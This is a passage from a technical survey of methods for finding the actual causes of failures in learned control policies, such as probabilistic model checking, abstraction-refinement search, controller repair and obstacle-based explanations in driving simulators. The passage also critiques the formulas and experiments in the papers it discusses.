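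The new order is also much faster, since it calls the model checker once for each cause instead of once for each run. On a 6,013-state model of an embedded control system, the time fell from 2,102 seconds to less than five. On a 117,222-state model of a train's speed and position sensors, it fell from about twelve hours to 43 minutes.

The earlier method needs a complete probabilistic counterexample, while the later one works from the model itself. Both give the share of the failure probability that each cause accounts for. This share measures how often a cause leads to failure, whereas a degree of responsibility measures how many other changes would be needed before the outcome depended on the cause. The events in these models are mostly component faults and movements of trains and cars, and none is a choice by a trained network. The models are continuous-time Markov chains, and Leitner-Fischer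 and Leue left discrete-time chains and MDPs for later work.

### Turning a learned policy into a Markov chain

To analyze a learned policy in this way, one first has to express it in a form that a model checker accepts. COOL-MC does this by building the induced Markov chain. Gross defines the chain's transition probabilities as

P_π(s, s′) = P(s, π(O(s)), s′).

Here P(s, a, s′) is the MDP's probability of moving from s to s′ after action a. The function O converts a model state into the network's numerical input, and π is the policy. The network affects the model only through the action it picks in each state, so the model checker doesn't have to analyze the network's weights.

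Gross and three colleagues presented COOL-MC in 2022. They connected it to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems. Storm normally builds a model from a written description alone, but COOL-MC also queries the network.

Later work also uses this chain. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) combines verification of the chain with an analysis of which neurons in the policy network are active together. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to policies for treating patients in intensive care. It analyzes the full MDP, which gives bounds for every possible policy, and then the chain for one policy. The tool also labels states using the user's own rules about the patient's condition, so the user can ask about medically meaningful groups of states instead of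 numbered ones. Gross's 2026 study of bridge maintenance uses the same construction.

The first step is routine for a policy with finitely many reachable states. The chain is exact, so a counterexample from it is a real counterexample to the policy in that model. However, the chain leaves out actions the policy does not take, which limits what a causal analysis of it can find.

### Causes in logged runs

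To find out where untaken actions could have led, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024) collected runs from many policies in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*. If one run failed and another succeeded from the same situation after a different action, the second run showed what could have happened in the first. They used 47 neural networks to drive a car out of a valley and more than 570 to land a spacecraft, both in standard simulated environments. They also analyzed a conventional autopilot for an F-16 fighter jet.

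The car must reach a flag on a hill within 100 steps, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. In one failed run, the network accelerated the car towards the flag at the first step. In a successful run from the same start, the car first accelerated away from the flag, up the opposite slope, which gave it enough momentum. The method therefore identifies the acceleration at the first step as the cause of the failure, which is the kind of specific answer an engineer wants.

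Their program searches for such pairs in two stages. It first searches a small share of the runs for a failed run that contains the suspected cause and a successful run that does not. If it finds none, it adds more runs. Once it has a candidate, it merges similar states into a coarser model that permits more behaviour than the original, and checks there that the suspected cause always leads to failure in comparable runs. If a run that exists only in the coarser model makes this check fail, the program removes that run and repeats the check. On the lander, the program handled 80,000 runs in under 250 seconds. A general-purpose solver without the two stages reached the time limit of 1,200 seconds at 20,000 runs.

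Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour's method is sound, meaning that any cause it reports satisfies the conditions it checks, but it may run forever without finding a cause that exists. They also leave out AC3, the minimality condition, which they do not consider the most important. The method therefore cannot prove that a cause is minimal or that no cause exists, both of which are possible with a finite model. Its results also hold only for the set of recorded runs, so a missing run can change them.

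The comparisons do not always isolate a single decision either. In one lander example, two runs reach the same position left of the landing pad. In one run, the lander fires its main engine and misses the pad, while in the other it fires its left engine and lands. A network always picks the same action in the same state, so the runs must come from different networks, which may also have made different decisions afterwards. In an F-16 example, the failed run begins with the throttle at 0.64 and the successful one with the throttle at 0. The runs also differ at the second step, where the failed run uses full throttle and more than twice as much elevator as the successful run. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour conclude that the first decision caused the failure, but this comparison does not show that changing that decision alone would have prevented it.

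### A probabilistic definition of actual cause

The 2024 method assumes that the system is deterministic. Rafieioskouei, Rogale and Bonakdarpour (2025), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality in Stochastic Systems*, extend the approach to chance. They do not follow Halpern in moving all randomness into the context, because they think this limits what one can say when noise or imprecise measurement affects the actions themselves. They use a definition that the philosopher Luke Fenton-Glynn proposed in 2017, which keeps the probabilities and compares them. In their wording, it has two conditions:

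PC1: With some probability above zero, the cause occurs and the effect follows.

PC2 requires that, in every alternative scenario where the cause does not occur and the contingency W is as it actually was, the effect is strictly less probable than in the actual scenario.

PC2 replaces the but-for test. It requires that the failure would have been less likely without the cause, whereas the but-for test requires that the failure would not have happened.

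Rafieioskouei and colleagues translate this into a formula about a Markov chain. Let c be true in the states that make up the suspected cause and e in the states where the system has failed. The central part is

P(¬e U (c ∧ P_{>0}(◇e))) > P(¬c U e).

The symbol U means "until" and ◇ means "eventually". The left-hand side is meant to give the probability of failing by way of the cause, and the right-hand side gives the probability of failing without passing through it. A further condition requires the two scenarios to agree on W.

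Their example is a small chain for the car in the valley. Each state records the car's position, its velocity and the acceleration that the controller chooses. From the start, noise takes the car with equal probability to one of two states:

- In the suspect state, the car is at position 0.3 with velocity 0.01 and accelerates forwards.
- In the other state, it is at position 0.4 with velocity 0.03 and does not accelerate.

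The flag is at 0.6, and the run fails if it ends before the car gets there. From the suspect state, the car moves with probability 0.7 to a state where it fails with probability 0.9, and with probability 0.3 to a state where it fails with probability 0.2. The probability of failing by way of the suspect state is therefore

0.5 × 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.345.

From the other state, the car fails with probability 0.3, so the probability of failing without the suspect state is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. Since 0.345 is greater than 0.15, Rafieioskouei and colleagues count the suspect state as the cause.

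However, the printed formula gives 0.5 for the suspect state, not 0.345. Its left-hand side is the probability of reaching a state where c holds and failure is still possible, not multiplied by the probability that the failure then happens.

A second problem with the formula is that it compares the actual scenario with scenarios that start in any state of the chain, including states in which the car has already failed. For those states the right-hand side is 1, which no probability can exceed, so read literally the formula would never accept any cause. The worked example avoids this by starting both calculations in the initial state.

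PC2 is about how likely failure is with the cause and without it, so the natural figures to compare are the conditional probabilities. The car fails with probability 0.345 / 0.5 = 0.69 if it goes through the suspect state and 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.30 if it does not. Comparing 0.5 or 0.345 with 0.15 is not quite right, because both numbers depend on how often the car reaches the suspect state. All three comparisons give the same verdict for the car, but not for the robot's icy bay.

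| Quantity for the suspected cause | Car, with and without the suspect state | Robot, with and without ice | Is ice a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of reaching it (printed formula) | 0.50 and 0.15 | 0.20 and 0.08 | Yes |
| Probability of failing by way of it (worked example) | 0.345 and 0.15 | 0.06 and 0.08 | No |
| Probability of failing, given that it occurs | 0.69 and 0.30 | 0.30 and 0.10 | Yes |

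In the first two rows, the second figure is the probability that the failure occurs and the suspected cause does not. In the third, it is the probability of failure given that the cause does not occur. Ice makes a crash three times as likely, but the comparison in the worked example rejects it because the bay is icy only one time in five. The printed formula accepts ice, but it would also accept almost any common condition from which a crash is still possible, even a harmless one. Only the third comparison tests whether the condition raises the risk, which is also the idea behind a separate family of probability-raising definitions.

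The definition also lacks a minimality condition. Suppose the suspected cause is the pair of the car's two possible first states. The car can't fail without passing through one of them, so the right-hand side is 0 and the pair counts as a cause. But the car passes through one of them in every run, including runs where it reaches the flag.

### Searching with a constraint solver

To find a cause automatically, Rafieioskouei and colleagues hand the problem to an SMT solver. Such a solver looks for values that satisfy a set of logical and arithmetical constraints, or shows that none exist. The main unknown is a function that marks which states belong to the cause. For every state s, the constraints also define three probabilities, each calculated backwards from the ends of the runs:

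- The probability of failing from s is 1 in a failed state and 0 in a safe final state. Elsewhere it is the average over the next states, weighted by the probability of moving to each.
- The probability for the actual scenario is 1 in a cause state from which failure is possible, and 0 if the run ends or fails without reaching one. Elsewhere it is again a weighted average.
- The probability for the alternative scenario is 1 in a failed state, and 0 in a cause state or a safe final state. Elsewhere it is a weighted average.

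The solver must find a marking for which the second probability exceeds the third. It must also check that both scenarios agree on W. Since one run may take more steps than another, the runs only have to go through the same sequence of values for W, ignoring repetitions. In the car example, W is empty, so this check has no effect.

If the solver finds a marking, that marking is the cause. If it proves that there is none, the chain contains no cause, which the 2024 method could not establish. But the second calculation, which gives 0.5 for the car, has the same problem as the formula, because it assigns the value 1 as soon as the run reaches the cause.

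This is slow on large chains because they have too many unknowns. Abstraction-refinement reduces the number of unknowns by grouping similar states and searching the smaller model first. It splits groups only when necessary.

1. The user chooses some yes-or-no questions about a state. The example uses four: whether the velocity is at least 0.03, and whether the position is at least 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. States with the same answers form a group, which gives six groups.

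2. The states in a group may have different transition probabilities. The program therefore treats the group as a state of an MDP in which each "action" stands for one of the original states. These actions are only a device for keeping track of what is unknown and have nothing to do with the car's controls.

3. The program takes each group in turn as the suspected cause. It calculates the lowest possible probability of failing by way of the group and the highest possible probability of failing without it. If even the lowest is greater than the highest, the cause is certain to hold in the original chain as well.

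4. In the example, no group passes. The group that contains the suspect state has a lowest probability of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 by way of it and a highest of 0.15 without it. For another group the figures are 0.15 and 0.45.

5. The program now splits a group. It can pick the one with the most "actions" or the one with the widest range of failure probabilities. Here both rules select the group with the suspect state, which contains three original states and has failure probabilities from 0.2 to 0.9.

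6. After the split, the suspect state is a group by itself. The figures are 0.345 and 0.15, as in the full chain, and the search ends.

Failing to find a cause in a coarse model does not prove that there is none, so the program has to keep splitting. In the worst case, it ends up with the original chain.

The choice of formula also affects the search in this example. With the printed constraints, the group in step 4 would have had the value 0.5 instead of 0.1. It would have passed at once, and the program would have returned a group of three states without refinement. It is unclear from the published description which quantity the program used in the experiments.

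### Model sizes and run times

Rafieioskouei and colleagues tested the method on the same three systems as in 2024. The car uses a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates the value of each action and picks the best. The lunar lander uses a controller trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which improves a policy in small steps. The F-16 again uses a conventional controller, which plans ahead with a model of the aircraft and involves no learning. The table gives the times on one processor core with the faster of the two splitting rules, averaged over ten runs.

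| System | States in the chain | Solver alone | With abstraction-refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (DQN) | 4,558 | 40 s | 13 s |
| Car (DQN) | 27,547 | 18 s | 1.2 s |
| Lunar lander (PPO) | 47,915 | 39 s | 9.9 s |
| F-16, reaching a speed | 13,842 | 9,582 s | 396 s |
| F-16, reaching an altitude | 6,535 | 7,464 s | 320 s |

The speed-up for the largest F-16 chains is about 95%, from more than two and a half hours to under seven minutes. On small chains, grouping can take more time than it saves. For an F-16 chain with 101 states, the solver alone took about a second, and both versions with abstraction were slower.

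The number of states predicts computation time poorly. An F-16 chain with 13,842 states took about 250 times as long as a lander chain with 14,200 states. Rafieioskouei and colleagues attribute this to the F-16 chains being deeper and branching less. Depth matters for learned agents because their failures may follow long sequences of decisions. Computation time also depends heavily on the questions the user chooses for grouping the states. Questions that are too coarse lead to many rounds of splitting, and if a group mixes failed and safe states, the failure probability itself becomes unclear.

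### What these chains represent

The chains must also be acyclic, meaning a run can never return to an earlier state. Rafieioskouei and colleagues require this because a causal model does not allow two events to cause each other. Many induced chains contain cycles. The blood bank, for instance, can have the same stock on two different Mondays. Adding the time to each state removes the cycles but multiplies the number of states. A chain with 1,000 states that runs for 200 steps could grow to 200,000 states, about four times the size of the largest chain in the experiments.

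A more serious problem is that the probabilities do not describe any real wind or sensor. The three environments are deterministic, so Rafieioskouei and colleagues added the randomness themselves. For each state, they drew a random number of next states, placed these by adding noise to the state that the simulator produced, and gave them random probabilities that add up to 1. This is enough to measure how fast the method runs, but the verdicts depend on the probabilities. If the random draw for the car had given the suspect state a probability of 0.2 instead of 0.5, the probability of failing through that state would have been 0.138, against 0.24 without it. The state would then not have counted as a cause in the worked comparison, even though the risk from it would still have been 0.69.

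Even with measured probabilities, the method would have trouble identifying decisions. In an induced chain, the policy's action is fixed in every state, so the only alternatives are different outcomes of chance. The car's suspect state includes forward acceleration and the other state includes none, but the two also differ in position and velocity, so comparing them can't show whether the acceleration mattered. The robot's chain has the same limitation. Its icy state would read "ice, full speed", although going slowly on the ice would have been no safer.

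The cases that Rafieioskouei and colleagues describe in detail support this. For one F-16 failure, the cause is a state with an altitude of 1,293 feet and particular values for airspeed, angle of attack, pitch and G-force, but no control input. From this state, the aircraft is certain to exceed its G-force limit. Noise could instead have taken it to any of three other states, from which the probability of failure was at most 0.19. The aircraft had climbed so quickly that the controller corrected sharply with the elevator. An engineer learns where the run went wrong, but not whether the controller should have climbed more slowly or corrected more gently.

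For the lunar lander, the description does include an action, since the main engine is firing. The lander fails with probability 0.76 from one neighbouring state and never from another. The first state is slightly higher and closer to the middle of the landing pad. Again, this compares places the lander might have drifted to, and no test changes whether the engine is firing while leaving the lander where it is.

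An MDP would allow that test, because it contains the actions that the policy did not choose. The robot's MDP shows immediately that speed matters in a busy bay but not on ice. Rafieioskouei and colleagues propose future work that extends to MDPs and to models in which the agent sees only part of the state.

They also do not compute a degree of responsibility. Their program returns a set of states that satisfies the definition, but it does not rank the decisions in a run. The method that Leitner-Fischer and Leue developed with Kuntz starts from a probabilistic counterexample but, unlike the work of Rafieioskouei and colleagues, does not analyze learned policies. Neither approach uses a probabilistic counterexample to compute a degree of responsibility for each decision of a learned policy.

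For a small deterministic model, the missing step is straightforward. For the agent that never brakes, a program can list all eight combinations of braking decisions and find that each decision has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If braking only makes a crash less likely, the program also needs a rule for determining when the outcome depends on a decision. PC2 is one such rule, but it compares probabilities over many runs, while the degree of responsibility concerns a single run and the chance events in it.

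## The case for testing causes in a simulator

With a finite model, a program can compute from the listed transitions whether a changed run would still end in a crash. A simulator can test this by running the changed case. Under Halpern's 2015 definition, one run is enough to check one proposed change, and nobody has to write down the structural equations.

The simulator must be able to restart from the same state, and the same change must always give the same result. In a random environment, this means reusing the same random draws. Testing this way does not require a list of states or access to the network's weights, so it suits agents such as self-driving cars, whose positions and sensor readings vary continuously and whose controllers may belong to another company.

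Testing causes in a simulator can take many runs, because each run tests only one alternative. The number of runs depends heavily on what the tester changes and in what order.

### Lessons from software debugging

Software engineers have long found causes by testing. In *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, Cleve and Zeller (2000) argue that analysing a failed run can rule out a cause but that "only testing can show its presence". Their method, delta debugging, starts with all the circumstances that might have contributed to a failure, splits them into parts, and checks whether one part alone still produces the failure. If so, it continues with that part. If not, it tries leaving out smaller pieces.

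In one case, the web browser Mozilla crashed when a user printed a certain page. The user had performed 95 actions, which 39 test runs reduced to three. Another 57 runs reduced the page from 896 lines to one.

Ideally, the remaining set is minimal in the sense of AC3, so that no smaller part of it produces the failure. Proving this by testing alone can take 2ⁿ − 1 runs for n circumstances. Cleve and Zeller therefore settle for 1-minimality, which means that removing any single circumstance makes the failure disappear. Removing several at once might still leave a failure.

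A 1-minimal set is also minimal if failures are monotone, meaning that adding circumstances to a failing set never makes the failure disappear. Tao and Xue (2025) point out in *Accelerating Delta Debugging through Probabilistic Monotonicity Assessment* that failures in real programs are not always monotone. The same is true of moving agents, since an extra obstacle may make a car steer away from the one it would have hit.

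### Blaming the controller

In *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023) test the behaviour of a learned controller (a policy that steers a machine). They start from one failed run of a deterministic system and treat the network as a function they can replace with any other. They assume that the network's output changes gradually with its input and that a tiny change to the controller does not affect the outcome.

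1. Every possible input gets its own variable, whose value is the controller's output for that input. Because the inputs are continuous, there are infinitely many variables.

2. To make the number finite, the program divides the inputs and outputs into cells. A simplified controller gives the same output, the centre of an output cell, for every input in an input cell. The program keeps halving the cells until this controller approximates the original and fails as well.

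3. It then describes the output for each input cell by yes-or-no variables, each of which records whether the output reaches a certain level. Raising an output from level 5 to level 8 changes three of these variables, and raising it to level 12 changes seven, including the same three. A smaller change in behaviour is therefore a smaller set of changed variables, which is what AC3 compares.

4. The program gives every input cell a random output and runs the simulator. It repeats this until a controller succeeds or the limit on samples is reached.

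5. If a controller succeeds, the program moves it back towards the original, one variable at a time. It keeps each reversal that leaves the run successful and cancels the others. The variables that still differ from the original at the end are the reported cause.

Lu and colleagues tried this on the car in the valley, which had to reach the flag in fewer than 110 steps. They divided position into 18 intervals and velocity into 14, giving 252 input cells, each with 20 possible outputs. The random search found three controllers that reached the flag, and all three still reached it after their outputs were moved back towards the original controller's. The first still differed from the original in 153 cells. Lu and colleagues conclude that the original controller's outputs in these cells caused the failure.

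This does not narrow the fault down much, since 153 cells are 61% of the controller's behaviour. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour compared recorded runs of the same kind of car and pointed to the acceleration at the first step.

The set of 153 cells also cannot be minimal. The car is in one cell at each step, so the repaired run, which takes fewer than 110 steps, visits at most 110 cells. Restoring the original output in a cell that the run never visits does not affect the run, so the car still reaches the flag. At least 43 of the 153 cells are therefore unnecessary.

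One likely reason is that the published procedure goes through the variables only once. Suppose a random controller swerves, accelerates and then brakes, none of which the original did, and just misses an obstacle. The procedure first undoes the swerve, but the car is going too fast and crashes, so the swerve stays. Next it undoes the acceleration, and the car is still safe. At this lower speed braking alone would be enough, but the procedure does not try undoing the swerve again.

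More passes would solve that problem, but they would guarantee only 1-minimality, which means that no single remaining change can be undone safely. Suppose the remaining changes are to brake, to swerve left and to steer back right, and that braking alone would have prevented the crash. If only the braking is undone, the car hits the obstacle, and if only one of the steering movements is undone, it leaves the road. Both steering movements could still be undone together.

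Lu and colleagues' random search stops at the first successful repair it finds, so it may miss a smaller one. Their proof of minimality is therefore mistaken in arguing that the search would have returned a smaller repair if one existed. Their faster variant, which uses binary search to move back towards the original, has the same problem. It took 880 simulator runs instead of 1,231 and cut the time from about two and a half hours to under an hour and a half.

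Lu and colleagues quote the 2005 definition, under which each variable in a minimal repair, like each missed braking, would be a cause by itself. Only the 2015 definition would treat the whole set as one cause.

None of this affects the repair. The changed controllers reached the flag in simulation, so the original controller's behaviour did make a difference to the failure.

### Clearing the controller

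If the random search finds no successful controller, Lu and colleagues conclude that the cause probably lies elsewhere, for example in the environment or another component. The number of failed samples they require is

N = (1/p − 1) × z²,

rounded up, where p is the largest share of successful controllers they are willing to overlook and z depends on the confidence level. For p = 0.001 and 95% confidence, z is 1.96 and N is 3,838. After that many failures in a row, they can say with 95% confidence that at most one in a thousand of the possible controllers would have succeeded.

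This is weak evidence that the controller was not at fault. Each of the 252 cells can have any of 20 outputs, so there are about 10³²⁸ possible controllers, and a thousandth of them is still about 10³²⁵. Lu and colleagues acknowledge the problem.

This problem is worst for tasks that require precision. If avoiding a crash took one particular output in each of only ten cells, about one random controller in ten trillion would avoid it. The search would almost certainly find that the controller was not a cause, even though changing ten cells would have prevented the crash. The car in the valley requires less precision, since random outputs got it to the flag three times.

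### Repairs beyond a single run

Lu and colleagues' method repairs the run from one starting state, and they note that the repaired controller may fail from others. A later paper, *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* (Lu, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2023), describes a search meant to prevent this. It repairs the controller for as many starting states as it can while protecting those from which the controller already succeeds.

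*Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that repairs a controller for a whole region of starting states at once. The program calculates every state that the system might reach from that region. When it finds a possible violation, it looks for safer actions at the last step, and if that is too late to avoid the danger, it works backwards through earlier steps. It changed only 39 cells for a simulated car. For a docking task, it changed 3,309, less than 0.001% of the total.

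These tasks differ from the car in the valley, so the counts are not directly comparable, but they show that a repair can change far less than 61% of a controller. However, the method requires a model of the dynamics that reliably bounds where each action can lead, which a black-box simulator does not provide. Such a repair also does not identify the cause of a particular failure. The simulated car had behaved safely in all 1,000 sampled runs before Kresse and colleagues changed its controller, so they were removing a possible danger, which may have appeared only because their bounds were cautious.

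### Blaming the scene

In *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026) alter the controller's surroundings and leave the controller unchanged. In their experiments, a neural network steers a car along a track, using a laser scanner to detect obstacles. Each obstacle has a variable that is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is removed. The shape of the track is part of the context and stays the same.

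They look for a sufficient explanation, which is a minimal set of obstacles that reproduces the crash when the other candidates are removed. They add two rules to keep the explanation relevant to that crash.

- Only obstacles that the car observed can be part of the explanation. If the car crashes early, obstacles near the end of the track had no influence on it. They stay in the simulation, though, because the car may reach them once other obstacles are gone.

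- The car must crash in the same way, for example by hitting the same obstacle. In one of their scenes, the car still crashes after they remove the second obstacle, but it does so elsewhere. The remaining obstacles therefore do not explain the original crash.

The second rule requires the user to judge which crashes count as the same outcome, and that choice affects the answer. If any crash counted, the explanation could describe a different accident, but if the whole path had to match, almost any change would alter the outcome and there would be nothing to explain.

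### Estimating responsibility from samples

To avoid testing every set of obstacles, Elimelech and colleagues estimate each obstacle's degree of responsibility and try the most responsible ones first. An obstacle that is part of a cause has a degree of responsibility of 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest set of obstacles that contains it and is necessary for the crash.

The program removes random sets of obstacles and runs the simulator for each. It records the sets whose removal changed the outcome, then discards any set that contains a smaller recorded one. Each obstacle scores 1/n, where n is the size of the smallest remaining set it belongs to, or 0 if it belongs to none. The program then starts without the observed obstacles and puts them back in order of their scores until the original crash happens again. Finally, it looks for a smaller set among the obstacles it has put back.

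The estimates can be too high or too low. Suppose removing obstacle 1 is enough to prevent the crash and obstacle 2 is irrelevant. If the sample includes a run with both obstacles removed but none with only obstacle 1 removed, each obstacle gets an estimated degree of 1/2, although the correct degrees are 1 and 0. Such errors only slow down the search for an explanation, because the program checks every candidate in the simulator, but this check doesn't correct the degrees for someone who wants to use them directly.

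Elimelech and colleagues tested the method on 32 crashes, eight for each number of obstacles. The table gives the median number of simulator runs, including those used for sampling.

| Obstacles | Testing every set | Guided search, 100 samples | Guided search, 200 samples | Guided search, 300 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64 | 137 | 237 | 337 |
| 9 | 192 | 177 | 342 | 442 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 621 | 335 | 435 |
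| 15 | 1,152 | 1,261 | 399 | 435 |

The guided search found explanations as small as those from the exhaustive search, with a median of two to three obstacles. With 200 samples, it needed about a third as many runs for 12 or 15 obstacles, but for 6 or 9 obstacles the sampling used more runs than it saved. With 100 samples, guidance helped slightly for 9 obstacles but not for 15, because the ranking was too poor and the final search took over a thousand runs.

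The exhaustive search is also a slow baseline, since it tests every set even after finding a small explanation. If the car observed eleven obstacles, there are 2,048 sets, but only 231 contain one to three obstacles. A search that began with the smallest sets and stopped at the first success would find a three-obstacle explanation in at most 231 runs, fewer than the guided search's 399.

### Reproducing a crash or preventing it

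A sufficient explanation shows how to reproduce the crash, but not how to prevent it. Reproducing the crash helps with debugging when failures are rare. In the example of the two arsonists, each match is a sufficient explanation of the fire, but removing one match would not prevent the fire.

*Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems* (Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds necessary explanations, which are minimal sets of obstacles whose removal from the original scene changes the outcome. Because the obstacles do not affect one another, necessary explanations are the same as actual causes under the 2015 definition when removing obstacles is the only intervention allowed.

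In one scene, a car hits obstacle 6. Obstacles 3, 5 and 6 together are a sufficient explanation because they reproduce the crash by themselves and no smaller subset of them does. But removing obstacle 3 from the full scene does not prevent the crash, because obstacles 1, 5 and 6 are also sufficient. Removing both 1 and 3 does prevent it, so {1, 3} is a necessary explanation, even though those two obstacles alone could not cause the crash. Removing obstacle 6 would also prevent the crash, but that is uninteresting because the car cannot hit an obstacle that is not there.

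Yaacov and colleagues say that neither kind of explanation can be deduced from the other. For classifiers, however, *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes each necessary set as a minimal set containing at least one member of every sufficient set, and vice versa. If {3, 5, 6} and {1, 5, 6} were the only sufficient sets, the necessary sets would be {5}, {6} and {1, 3}.

This does not refute Yaacov and colleagues, because the connection requires the complete list of sufficient sets and their program usually stops after finding one. The connection also requires that a sufficient set stay sufficient whatever else is in the scene. The definition of a sufficient set for classifiers includes this requirement, but Yaacov and colleagues test a set only on an otherwise empty track. A set that causes a crash there may not cause one in the full scene, where another obstacle could divert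 the car.

To find necessary explanations, they again sampled random removals, this time 50, and ranked the obstacles by estimated responsibility. They tested fifteen track configurations in two driving simulators, the simple LiteRacer and the more realistic MetaDrive. Each configuration had 100 crashes with 15 to 19 obstacles, all of which the car had observed. They did not allow the obstacle that the car hit to be removed, which ruled out the uninteresting answer that the car crashed because that obstacle was there.

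The baseline here is an exhaustive search that starts with the smallest sets and stops as soon as it succeeds, which makes it fairer than the baseline in the earlier study. The guided search still needed fewer runs in every case. With 18 obstacles on one LiteRacer track, the average fell from 300 runs to 66. On a curved road in MetaDrive with 19 obstacles, it fell only from 340 to 324, so the ranking saved only slightly more runs than its sampling used.

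### Using a necessary explanation to avoid the crash

Yaacov and colleagues also tested whether necessary explanations help find a similar scene without the original crash. Their program uses a third of its simulator runs to find these explanations, then uses the rest to move only the obstacles in them. They compared it with random changes and with DeCaF, which learns from earlier successes and failures where to look for a safe scene.

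With 400 runs in LiteRacer, their program and random changes both avoided the original crash every time, while DeCaF sometimes failed. Because random changes did as well, the success rate there is weak evidence that the explanations were useful. The difference was clearer on MetaDrive's straight road. With 19 obstacles and 100 runs, the program succeeded in 70% of scenes, compared with 30% for random changes and 25% for DeCaF. It also stayed closer to the original scene on almost every track, which suggests that the explanations identified obstacles that mattered.

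Success here means that the original failure does not occur. A run in which the car misses obstacle 6 but hits obstacle 8 counts as a success, because the two crashes are of different types. A necessary explanation likewise guarantees only that the original crash would not have happened. For a safety property that forbids every collision, an engineer would have to require a run without any crash.

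### How far an obstacle has to move

Removing an obstacle is a drastic change, and scores based on removal can be too coarse to rank obstacles. In an example from *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs* (Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues, 2026), removing any one of five obstacles prevents a crash. So all five have degree of responsibility 1, although only three belong to the sufficient explanation.

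They therefore let obstacles move and take the distance into account. An obstacle's score becomes 1/(1 + d), where d is the size of the smallest change that prevents the crash and involves that obstacle. In the example, the three obstacles in the explanation score 0.90, 0.66 and 0.55, and the other two score 0.38 and 0.36. In tests with 10 to 14 obstacles, this ranking led to an explanation in fewer runs than the removal-based ranking did.

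The new score is useful for searching, but it is on a different scale from the degree of responsibility. The paper presents the original measure as the special case in which d counts the changed variables. A but-for cause would then have d = 1 and a score of 1/2, whereas its degree of responsibility is 1. To recover the original measure, d would have to count only the changes beyond the first. Scores based on physical distance also depend on the unit of length, so they can rank obstacles in one scene but have no fixed meaning across systems.

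### Testing a decision at one moment

None of these methods identifies a decision at a particular moment in the run. Lu and colleagues blame rules of the form "in this range of positions and velocities, accelerate this much". If the car is in the same range at steps 12 and 40, changing the rule changes both actions, so the test cannot show which of them mattered. This approach is better suited to an engineer deciding which part of a policy to change than to someone investigating a single run.

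When Elimelech and colleagues or Yaacov and colleagues test a crash, they keep the controller's policy fixed, so only the surroundings can be a cause. For the delivery robot's crash in the loading bay, they might identify the ice as a cause, while Lu and colleagues might identify the rule that sends the robot along the short route. Both answers could be correct, but the second is more useful to the robot's owner, who can change the policy but not the weather.

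A simulator could also test individual decisions by restoring the state at one step, forcing a different action there and letting the policy continue. Cleve and Zeller similarly used a debugger to skip individual statements in a run of a short program, and after 176 partial runs they had a 1-minimal list of the statements that mattered to its output.

The car in the valley takes up to 110 steps, each with 19 alternative outputs, so testing every change to one decision would take at most 2,090 runs. A run took about 7.4 seconds in Lu and colleagues' experiments, so the whole test would take a little over four hours. It would find every decision that made the difference on its own, within the 20 permitted outputs. If the failure is over-determined, like the crash of the agent that never brakes, the program has to change two decisions together. Testing the roughly 2.2 million such pairs of changes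 would take around six months on the same processor. Testing larger combinations would require sampling or a ranking, and the program could no longer prove that it had found every cause.

### Explanations from inside the network

A simulator can show that an action caused the failure, but not why the network chose that action. In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) try to find out why by looking inside the network. They study policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements.

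Such a network represents many things at once, and no single number inside it has a clear meaning. Ahmed and colleagues train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the first network's activity into features, only a few of which are active at a time. They name a feature after a fact such as "the gripper closes next" if that fact is nearly always true when the feature is active. They then check the names on runs they didn't use to choose them.

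Suppose a robot closes its gripper before reaching a bowl. An observer can't easily tell whether it misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. If the feature for closing the gripper is active while the feature for being near the bowl is not, Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the policy decided to close too early. Their explanation therefore refers to a particular moment, unlike explanations from the simulator methods described above.

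To test whether the features influence the robot, each was held at a high value in turn while the policy ran. In the policy OpenVLA, this moved the arm in the expected direction for 12 of 14 movement features. In another policy, π0.5, it moved the arm along the right axis but in the opposite direction. The features are clearly connected to the actions, but a feature's effect cannot be known from its name alone.

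The system detected failures much more reliably than it diagnosed them. For π0.5 in simulation, it caught 99% of failures and raised a false alarm in 3% of successful runs. But it identified the right category for only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures and about a third of π0.5 failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to the list of facts the system uses for diagnosis, which does not cover every stage of a task.

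The causal argument also has a gap. To explain an alarm, the system ranks features by their contribution to a score that separates failed runs from successful ones. A feature can rank high because it accompanies failures without causing them. Holding a feature at a high value shows that it can move the arm, but not that its activity caused this failure. To test that, one could restore the robot to the moment before the gripper closed, suppress the feature for closing, and let the policy continue. If the robot then picked up the bowl, the feature's activity would be a but-for cause of the failure.

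## The case for ranking decisions over many runs

Testing every pair of changes to a single run could take months, and the answer would apply only to that run. An engineer who wants to repair a policy needs to know which decisions matter across all its possible runs. Some researchers therefore rank states instead of looking for exact causes. They change the policy's decisions at random over thousands of runs and measure how strongly the changes in each state correlate with the outcome.

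Pouget and colleagues developed this approach for learned policies. They argue that trying every possible set of changed decisions is intractable even in simple environments. Chance affects the outcome, and some decisions matter only in combination with others. Software engineers face similar complications when looking for bugs in large programs, so Pouget and colleagues borrowed one of their techniques.

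### Statistical fault localisation

In spectrum-based fault localisation, a tool runs a program on many inputs and records which statements each run executed and whether the run passed or failed. A statement is suspicious if it appears mostly in failing runs.

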